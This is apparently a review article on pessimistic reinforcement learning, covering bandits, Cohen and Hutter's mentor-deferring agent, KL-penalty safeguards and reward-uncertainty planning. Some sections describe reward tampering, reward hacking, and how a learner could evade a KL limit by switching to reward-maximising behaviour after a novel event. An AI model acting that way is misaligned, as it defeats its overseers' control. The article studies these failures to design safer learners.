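# Pessimistic online reinforcement learning under an imperfect model or an imprecise reward

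## Online learning, imprecise rewards and the idea of pessimism

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out from experience how to act to collect as much reward as possible. In online reinforcement learning, the learner gathers data through its own actions. It acts while its model of the world is still poor, so an error in that model, or in the reward its designers wrote down, affects what it does. One remedy is pessimism, which means choosing actions by a low but credible estimate of their value instead of the average estimate. Pessimism steers the learner away from options that look good only because of an error, but also away from the trials that would expose the error. Researchers disagree about how to keep the protection without stopping the learning.

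### Decisions, values and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. For example, in a program that helps a doctor treat a patient over several months, the state is the patient's condition, the action is a treatment, and the reward might be the improvement in vital signs. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

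The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write it as $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, by the rule of thumb $1/(1-\gamma)$ in Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. The value of an action in a given state is the discounted reward the learner can expect after taking that action there and following the policy from then on.

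Cumulative regret measures the reward that a learner loses while it is still learning, which the value of its final policy leaves out. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines regret as the expected total reward of the best fixed action over $T$ rounds, minus that of the actions the learner took. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to $T$, the learner keeps making mistakes indefinitely. The monograph introduces regret through the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state, in which each action is an "arm" with its own unknown expected reward. After each round the learner observes only the reward of the arm it chose, just as a doctor who prescribes one drug does not find out how the patient would have fared on another.

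### Four ways to be wrong

The doctor's program may have too little data. For example, only ten patients may have taken a drug, and they did well by luck. Theorists call this epistemic uncertainty. Data from more patients would remove it, but not the chance variation between one person and the next.

A different problem arises when the program cannot represent the true model. Suppose that all its models make a patient's response depend only on the dose, while the real response also depends on diet. More data will then identify the best of the wrong models. Theorists use the term realizability for the assumption that the program's models include the true one. Steier describes this as a strong assumption and warns that, where it fails, the error compounds as the algorithm computes the values of earlier steps from those of later ones.

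The reward can be flawed even if the program models patients perfectly. It is imprecise if the designers know it only within bounds. For example, a panel of clinicians may agree that a bout of nausea should subtract between one and three points, but not on an exact figure. Treating more patients does not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about what the clinicians want. The reward may also be a proxy, as when the program earns points for a lower blood-pressure reading but the doctor cares about the patient's health in ten years. Even a very precise reading may not reflect that long-term health. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended reward.

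By itself, a margin of error around an average accounts only for the shortage of data. To handle the other errors on this list, a cautious learner needs an uncertainty set, which is a set of world-models or reward functions that it still treats as possible. Someone must have included the right alternatives in that set.

### Adding or subtracting the uncertainty

Suppose that the learner has tried arm $i$ on $n_i$ occasions, with an average reward of $\hat\mu_i$. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, use the bounds

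$$\hat\mu_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2 n_i}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is a small tolerated probability of error. With two arms and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.43 after ten tries and about 0.04 after a thousand. The optimist picks the arm with the highest upper end and the pessimist picks the arm with the highest lower end. In the bandit literature these rules go by the names upper confidence bound and lower confidence bound. (In the version that Sentenac and colleagues analyse, the lower bound also never falls: it keeps the highest level it has reached.)

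The method is much the same with many states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the pessimistic value of action $a$ in state $s$ as $\hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$, an estimate minus a penalty that is large where there is little data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) subtracts the penalty at every step of the recursion that computes values, so uncertainty about a later state also lowers the value of the actions that lead to it.

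They also point out that this is equivalent to a worst-case calculation, which finds the policy that does best when an adversary picks the world from the set that the data leave plausible. This problem is called a robust Markov decision process. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) works out which uncertainty sets correspond to several other pessimistic methods, including some whose code contains no explicit set. These calculations follow the maximin rule, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best policy, can choose a different policy for the same set of worlds.

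### Why pessimism suits a fixed dataset

In many applications the learner may not experiment. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) observe in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that trials in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Jiang and Xie give the example of patients and students, who would suffer from a beginner's mistakes. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner works instead from records of past decisions and commits to a policy at the end.

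An offline learner cannot correct a wrong guess. Standard algorithms value a state by the highest estimate among its actions, and an action that never occurs in the records may rank highest only because its estimate started high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes this failure to the missing corrective signal. An online learner would take the action, receive a poor reward and lower the estimate. Offline, the estimate stays too high and raises the estimated values of earlier states.

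Buckman and colleagues turned this into a general theorem about choosing by an estimate. Let $f(x)$ be the true worth of an option, $\hat f(x)$ its estimated worth, $x^*$ the truly best option and $\hat x$ the one that looks best. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \inf_x \big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \big) + \sup_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big).$$

The infimum is small as long as there is one good option that the estimate does not undervalue by much. The supremum is the largest overestimate among all the options. Overvaluing a single bad option can therefore determine the choice, while undervaluing mediocre options does no harm, however many there are. The theorem holds whatever the source of the error in $\hat f$, so it covers a mistaken reward as well as a noisy estimate, though a penalty helps only if it is large where the mistake is large.

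Their illustration has 1,000 arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The first arm gives 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset holds 10,000 pulls of it. Each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset holds one pull of each. Almost certainly, at least one of these 999 bad arms gave 1 on its only pull and so has an average of 1, while the first arm's average is almost certainly a little below 1. A learner that trusts averages therefore picks a bad arm nearly every time. With the bounds given above and $\delta = 0.05$, the first arm has a lower end of about 0.97 and an arm with one lucky pull has a lower end below zero, so a pessimistic learner correctly picks the first arm.

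Jiang and Xie give a short argument for why this works in general, using the bandit. The pessimist's chosen arm has a lower end at least as high as the best arm's, and its true reward is no worse than its own lower end. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best arm's true reward and the best arm's lower end, however uncertain the other arms are. Even when the records barely cover the best arm, the same argument guarantees a result nearly as good as any arm they cover well.

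For problems with many states, Buckman and colleagues scale the penalty by a parameter $\alpha$, from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (full penalty). Increasing $\alpha$ shrinks the supremum in their bound and removes it at $\alpha = 1$, but it also raises the weight on the uncertainty of the good comparison policy from 1 to 2. They expect the best value of $\alpha$ to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty has to vary between policies, because subtracting the same constant from every policy's estimated value doesn't change their ranking.

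Buckman and colleagues argue that this danger is common. In most real tasks, they say, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and data are scarce for nearly all of them, so the policy with the most inflated estimate is probably a bad one. This argument rests on plausibility, and their experiments give it moderate support. On an 8-by-8 gridworld, averaged over 1,000 trials, the methods behaved much as the theory predicts. On four small video games, they could test only a cruder kind of pessimism, which penalises departures from the recorded behaviour, because they had no sound way to compute a neural network's uncertainty. This method imitated the behaviour in good data and improved somewhat on the behaviour in mixed data. In the game Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation on datasets from which the method without any penalty learned to play almost perfectly. Each game result is an average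 of three runs.

The theoretical case for pessimism also depends on the criterion used. Judged by their worst results over all bandit problems, optimism and pessimism are equally good offline, up to logarithmic factors. Sentenac and colleagues report that pessimism does better under a criterion that accounts for how hard each problem is. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) credits pessimism with avoiding the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be overvalued, but acknowledges that pessimism still lacked a justification based purely on statistical decision theory.

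Pessimism can also leave the learner with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies how to select a good response when several reward functions still fit the data. In one of its examples, no response is good under all of these functions, so scoring each response by its minimum reward gives both candidates zero and cannot identify the good one.

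### Why online learners explore optimistically

Once the learner can act and observe the results, the argument about permanent errors counts against pessimism instead of for it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0. The learner tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.25, the second arm gives 0 on its first trial, and the learner never tries it again, so it never gets the observations that would correct its underestimate. Its expected reward is then 0.25 per round lower than the best arm's.

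An optimistic learner corrects its own mistakes because it chooses the arm with the highest upper end. If that arm gives high rewards, the choice was right, and if it gives low rewards, its upper end comes down. Sentenac and colleagues compare optimism with pessimism for a learner that starts with some past data and then plays $T$ rounds. In long runs, the optimist's worst-case regret against the best arm grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while the pessimist's grows in proportion to $T$. Making the run a hundred times as long therefore multiplies the optimist's regret by about ten and the pessimist's by about a hundred. In the problem that defeats the pessimist, the best arm has the fewest past observations and every other arm gives a constant reward. If the pessimist does not choose the best arm in the first round, it never will. Exploring is pointless when there is only one round, because the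 learner has no later round in which to use what it finds out.

### An untried option, and a trap

Suppose a learner chooses between two options in each round. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5. The learner has never tried the other option, and its evidence puts that option's value between 0.2 and 0.9. The true value is 0.8. A pessimistic learner compares 0.2 with 0.5 and takes the safe option. The reward it receives carries no information about the other option, so it makes the same choice in every later round. It loses 0.3 a round relative to the better option, or 300 over 1,000 rounds. An optimistic learner compares 0.9 with 0.5, tries the new option, observes 0.8 and stays with it. If the new option had given only 0.2, the optimist would have lost 0.3 once and gone back, though with noisy rewards it would need more than one trial. Losing 0.3 may be acceptable in exchange for protection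 in a single decision from fixed records, but the online pessimist loses that amount in every round.

All of this assumes that the learner can go back. Now let the untried option be, with probability $q$, a trap: a state from which the learner cannot recover. Falling in costs $L$ in total, compared with staying safe, and otherwise the option pays 0.8 throughout. Trying it gains 300 with probability $1-q$ and loses $L$ with probability $q$, so it pays on average only if

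$$q < \frac{300}{L + 300}.$$

If $L$ is 500, the total reward from the safe option over the 1,000 rounds, the threshold is 37.5%, and a learner that maximizes average reward should accept quite a large risk. If $L$ is 100,000, because the trap does damage far beyond the lost reward, the threshold is about 0.3%. A longer run raises the threshold when the damage is a fixed amount, because there is more to gain. It makes no difference when the damage is the loss of all later reward, because the potential gain and loss then grow in proportion.

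Neither rule uses $q$. An optimist acts on its upper estimate of 0.9, so it tries the option however likely a trap is. A maximin learner whose uncertainty set includes a bad enough trap refuses the option whether the chance of a trap is one in two or one in a million. The learner cannot estimate $q$ by repeated trials either, because the first trap ends them. The knowledge has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a mentor (a human or trusted policy that can choose an action in the learner's place). If the mentor takes the untried option and receives a reward of 0.8, the pessimist can raise its lower estimate above 0.5 without having taken the risk on its own judgement.

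Proposals for pessimistic online learning therefore differ in whether the learner should be pessimistic about its model of the world or about the reward it was given. They also differ in who does the exploring that a pessimistic learner will not do itself.

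## The case for planning against the worst credible world, with a mentor to explore

Designers cannot forbid every harmful outcome individually because they cannot foresee them all. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a learner that is cautious about anything new. It plans for the worst world that is credible given its evidence, so its pessimism applies to the model of the world, not the reward function. The learner leaves exploration to a mentor and learns from the results.

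### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model takes the history so far and the next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each also has a prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. After every step the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability its model gave to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Cohen and Hutter do not assume that the world stays the same over time or that the agent can return to earlier states, so their setting includes traps.

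To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total. These models form its uncertainty set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then applies the maximin rule:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

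Suppose that the doctor's program has four models of how patients respond to a usual drug and a new one:

| World-model | Weight | Value of the usual drug | Value of the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

On average the new drug is worth about 0.79 and the usual drug about 0.49. With $\beta = 0.95$ the uncertainty set contains A, B and C. The worst case is then 0.4 for the usual drug and 0.1 for the new one, so the agent prescribes the usual drug. With $\beta = 0.85$ the set contains only A and B, and the agent prescribes the new drug.

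The agent also keeps a list of mentor-models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes the value the mentor would get if both were correct. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, which might be uniform between 0 and 2.

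In the example with $\beta = 0.95$, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would prescribe the new drug. If it draws A, the mentor's value exceeds its own by 0.5, and it defers with probability 25%. If it draws B, the gap is 0.4 and the probability is 20%. It does not defer if it draws C or D, and overall it defers in about 21% of steps. If the mentor's patients do well on the new drug, C and D lose weight. Once A and B together hold more than 0.95 of the weight, the agent prescribes the new drug itself.

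When every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the maximin rule cannot rank them, so a separate rule makes the agent always defer to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some small positive number, which ensures that this happens only finitely often.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy, then in the limit the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. The mentor provides the exploration that the pessimistic agent lacks.

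Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is any condition on the history and the next action, for example "this prescription will combine two drugs that no patient has taken together". Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true world-model and $c$ a positive constant that depends on the event. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

the agent never causes the event for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that does so, or the event never happens. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, and the designers need not know how to describe the event. They need only choose a class of world-models rich enough to contain a program that could detect it.

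The proof uses a decoy model that, for a given event $E$, matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. If checking for $E$ takes little enough computation, the decoy is also on the agent's list of models. Until $E$ happens, the decoy and the true model make identical predictions, so the decoy's weight stays at $c$ times the true model's weight. The models outside the uncertainty set have a total weight of less than $1-\beta$, so a decoy with more weight than that must be inside the set. Any policy that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise it defers to the mentor.

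The only remaining danger is that misleading data lower the true model's weight and, with it, the decoy's. By Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result on fair bets, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting level is at most $1/k$. Substituting the level at which the decoy could leave the uncertainty set gives the bound above.

The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, two actions, heads and tails, give rewards of 1 and 1/2. The mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, for an average reward of 3/4. However close $\beta$ is to 1, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, so it does not become a copy of the mentor as its pessimism increases.

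The agent improves only within narrow limits. A corollary of the safety theorem states that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take in the same position. The decoy argument applies equally to good and bad events, so an excellent drug that no mentor prescribes is as unattractive to the agent as a poison.

### How extreme the pessimism must be

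The bound is useful only if $1-\beta$ is much smaller than $c\,w$. Suppose that the true model has prior weight $w = 0.01$, that $c = 0.001$, and that the designers will tolerate a 5% chance of failure. Then

$$1-\beta = 0.05 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or 5 in 10 million. The agent has to plan against the worst of a set of models that holds 99.99995% of its belief.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a period of mentor-led experience can raise $w$ before the agent starts to act. If it raises $w$ to 0.5, the requirement relaxes to 2.5 in 100,000. But experience does not change $c$, because the decoy and the true model gain and lose weight together. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, $c = 0.001$ corresponds to an event that takes about 10 extra bits to describe. For an event of 30 bits, $c$ is about one in a billion, and even with $w = 0.5$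 the designers need $1-\beta$ to be about 2 in 100 billion.

This is awkward, because the proposal is motivated by harms too intricate for designers to define. A defender could answer that an intricate catastrophe often requires a simpler step that is also new. For instance, a program that has never ordered a drug from outside the hospital may avoid doing so, which would prevent every disaster that depends on such an order. How many catastrophes require such a simple first step is an open question.

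High values of $\beta$ also weaken the case that the agent will be useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform many human mentors, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. But with $w = 0.5$ and $c = 0.001$, 99% pessimism gives no guarantee, since the bound on the probability of failure is 20. An agent pessimistic enough to have the guarantee can exploit only patterns that are more than 99.99% certain, and human mentors presumably miss fewer of those.

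### Tampering with the reward signal

If an operator types an agent's reward into a computer, the agent could seize the keyboard and give itself the maximum reward forever. Cohen and Hutter discuss this danger, known as wireheading, in an informal appendix. They imagine an agent with two models that fit its history equally well. In one, reward is the number typed at the keyboard, and in the other it is the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard once to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously leaves the keyboard alone, because tampering has a low value in the second. Cohen and Hutter say that this does not settle the matter.

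The safety theorem supports a somewhat stronger inference, that the agent can avoid tampering without having the right theory of what its reward means. Let $E$ be the first act of tampering. If a program in the agent's class can detect $E$, then with the stated probability, the decoy that assigns zero reward after $E$ keeps the agent away from the keyboard, even if tampering would actually yield the maximum reward. The agent only has to keep taking the decoy, a false but unrefuted theory, seriously.

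The theorem covers new kinds of reward hacking, but it gives no protection against a flaw that the mentor already triggers occasionally. In the coin-flip example, suppose heads gets a higher reward only because of a mistake in the reward function, and the designers actually prefer tails. The agent still picks heads more often than the mentor does, because the mathematics is the same. Likewise, if doctors sometimes prescribe a drug that lowers the blood-pressure reading without helping the patient, the program can learn to prescribe it more consistently than they do.

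### Computation, time and trust

Nobody can run this agent on a problem of realistic size. The algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix lists every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, that makes more than $10^{414}$ sequences. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as a formal ideal and hope practical approximations will preserve its behaviour, but they test none.

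All the results also depend on the true world being on the agent's list. This is easy to accept if the list contains every computable world, but then the computation is intractable. Any list short enough to use may omit the true world.

Another weakness of the performance results is that, unlike the safety theorem, they hold only in the limit. They do not show how much reward the agent loses on the way, or how often it calls the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gets around this by measuring regret against the best of several mentors. Its agent is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, which considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. Once this agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little more to gain from a novel situation and cannot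 rule out a large loss, so it leaves exploration to the mentors. Its regret by time $T$ is of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$. Leaving out $\epsilon$ and the constants, that is about 10,000 after a million steps, or 1% of the maximum total reward if the reward per step is at most 1. The paper also proves that the agent takes no unsafe action of a simple kind that the mentors would never take. Both results are still limited to an agent that cannot be computed.

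The guarantees also depend on the mentor. A poor mentor sets a low floor for performance, and the safety theorem does not cover the mentor's actions. The coin-flip example shows why this exemption matters. An observer watching the agent will eventually become 99% certain that someone is favouring heads, which would be unlikely to happen if the mentor made every choice. If a program in the agent's class can detect that event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not take the action that makes the observer 99% certain. The mentor must then take it, on a turn when the agent has deferred, and may not realise it.

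Cohen and Hutter nevertheless think it is safer for the agent to call the mentor than for the mentor to watch and intervene. A watching mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the sequence is so elaborate that the mentor would never take it by accident.

### Why staying close to an imitation is not enough

Since the agent must learn what its mentor would do, it might seem simpler to build an imitation of the mentor and forbid the learner to stray far from it. Developers of language models have commonly done something similar. They first train a model to predict human text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a limit or penalty on how far it departs from the original. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a learner's policy $\pi$ and a base policy $b$, it is

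$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\right],$$

where $a$ is the sequence of actions. Its unit is the nat. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the learner to follow with certainty a course of action to which the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 22,000.

Penalizing divergence from the base policy would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were the trusted person, because anything that person would never do would carry an infinite penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the safeguard can fail when the base policy is only a Bayesian imitation of the person. The imitation cannot rule out every action it has never seen, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do. A learner can copy those probabilities exactly and have zero divergence from the imitation, even though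 its divergence from the person is infinite.

Their main theorem shows how a learner could exploit this. For any hypothesis about how the person behaves, there is an altered version in which the person behaves the same way until some new event occurs and from then on pursues high reward by any means. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the altered version takes $\Delta$ more bits to write down, a prior that favours short programs gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. A learner can therefore wait for a simple new event and then switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, with a total divergence of roughly $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, that is about 14 nats. The construction resembles the decoy in the 2020 safety proof, except that this unrefuted hypothesis permits the agent's behaviour instead of deterring it.

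More demonstrations barely help, because the bound does not depend on how much data the imitator was trained on. As simple events happen, the simplest event still to come does become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Switching to total variation distance, another common measure, makes things worse because the learner then raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the imitation is perfect.

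An experiment with a language model tested part of this reasoning. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral, an open model, served as both the student and the base policy. The agent earned reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the full reward. When the agent could diverge from the base policy by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Further silence added little, because the base model predicted more silence once the conversation had gone quiet. With a 10-nat limit, the agent moved in the same direction with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and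 over the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

This is evidence that a learner can push a predictive model into a simple pattern that few real teachers would follow. But as the authors acknowledge, the experiment did not test the theory's claim that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The sample was also small: three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

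Their remedy is to make the imitation pessimistic, using the method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of credible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives two treatments probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator assigns them 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

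The agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, though the total number of requests can still grow without limit. Cohen and colleagues report that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite over an infinite lifetime. A standard inequality then implies that the expected number of requests in $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$.

Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model. The authors suggest that an ensemble, several models that learn the same task separately, might approximate the set of credible models. They hesitate to recommend this where the outcome could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might miss a possibility that matters. They also accept that a learner held close to human behaviour may achieve much less than a more capable one could.

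### Asking for help without a list of worlds

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they could not recover from, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they entered one. Its method needed fewer interventions than earlier ones. However, it relies on a human who can put the object back, and no such rescue is possible from a real trap.

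Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider irreparable mistakes. They object that the Bayesian approach needs a computable posterior and a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of survival. It never observes the payoffs and can only ask the mentor which action to take. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. To let the learner reuse advice in new situations, they assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with an added risk that grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two. They call this local generalization.

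Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. In general, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of possible inputs into many small sections and makes the right action in each one independent of the others, so a query reveals nothing outside its own section. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the learner must guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections. When the payoffs change as steeply as the proof allows, each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of about 1 in 40,000, but there are about 450,000 wrong guesses. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000.

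To avoid this result, Plaut and colleagues also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Their algorithm weights each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action.

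When $n$ numbers describe each input, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. These bounds hold for any finite run, whereas the performance results of 2020 hold only in the limit. However, the finite-run bounds are encouraging only for very simple inputs. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million rounds with $n = 1$ give a regret of about 0.01, with queries in about 10% of rounds. With $n = 10$, the regret is about 0.52, with queries in about 72% of rounds. A patient's record contains far more than ten numbers, although the relevant $n$ might be smaller if a good summary of the record exists.

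The 2024 paper left open whether a similar guarantee was possible when actions change later states and the learner must earn reward as well as survive. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that it is. Under local generalization and the usual assumptions of online learning, their algorithm's regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than $T$, even in Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret is again measured against the mentor, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will do better than the mentor.

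These methods need a correct measure of similarity instead of a list of possible worlds that includes the true one. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut concedes that the 2025 algorithm needs exact distances between states, which is unrealistic. He also reports experiments in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the wall. They let the agent hand over the rest of a level to a mentor and compared several rules for when it should do so. The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent handed over when its most probable action had a low probability, and under the other, it handed over with a fixed probability at every step. Several more elaborate detectors of unfamiliar situations, including an ensemble, did no better than handing over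 at random at the start of a level.

Plaut calls the success moderate at best. He adds that asking at a fixed rate works only because running to the wall is harmless in this game, so the agent can safely waste time before it calls for help. The result is also indirectly relevant to the proposal to approximate a pessimistic imitator with an ensemble, because the models in an ensemble may agree when they are all wrong.

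A learner without a mentor can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that chooses in each round between abstaining, which gives a reward of zero, and acting, which gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner explores cautiously outwards from situations it knows are safe. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and rewards do not change too abruptly between similar inputs, its regret against the best policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of features, so it is informative only for inputs with few features. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve such regret if every input is far from familiar ones, because the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would give a positive reward.

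## The case for minimising worst-case regret over a set of reward functions

Cohen and Hutter's agent is unsure how the world works, but it observes its reward at every step. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, studied the reverse case in a series of papers from 2009 to 2011. Their planner knows how the world works but not exactly what its user wants. The user answers questions about the reward instead of taking over decisions as a mentor would. Regan and Boutilier also reject the maximin rule in favour of minimax regret, because they think maximin gives up too much reward and leads the planner to ask the wrong questions.

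### Rewards that nobody can state exactly

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Regan and Boutilier sought a near-optimal policy using as little information about the reward as possible. Patient data usually do not reveal the right reward, unless the goal is simply a measurable quantity. As Regan and Boutilier explain in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), someone has to turn general preferences into exact numbers, which people find very hard, and may have to do it again for every user. The effort is also often unnecessary, because many different reward functions lead to the same best policy.

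They therefore replace the reward function $r$ with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of feasible reward functions and call the result an imprecise-reward Markov decision process. The set contains every $r$ that satisfies the linear inequalities $Ar \le b$, which makes it a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The inequalities can come from an expert's bounds, a user's answers or observed behaviour. Some bound a single reward, such as "nausea subtracts between one and three points". Others link several, such as "nausea and a hospital stay together subtract at most five". Later work derives a set of feasible reward functions from the reward function that a designer wrote down.

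A policy enters the calculation through its visitation frequencies. The frequency $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a treatment always causes nausea in the first and third months, the frequency of nausea is $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. At one to three points a bout, nausea then subtracts between 1.81 and 5.43 points from the policy's value. In general the value is

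$$r \cdot f = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f(s,a),$$

which is linear in the reward and linear in the frequencies. The frequencies of all possible policies form a polytope too, here called $\mathcal{F}$. Tossing a coin between two policies at the start gives the average of their frequencies, so $\mathcal{F}$ includes every such mixture.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin policy solves

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ r \cdot f.$$

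Suppose each reward is bounded separately, with midpoint $m(s,a)$ and half-width $w(s,a)$. Visit frequencies are never negative, so every policy does worst when each reward is at its lower bound. Maximin is then ordinary planning with the reward $m - w$. This is the same calculation as subtracting an uncertainty penalty from an estimate, except that the penalty shrinks when the user answers a question, not when the learner gathers data.

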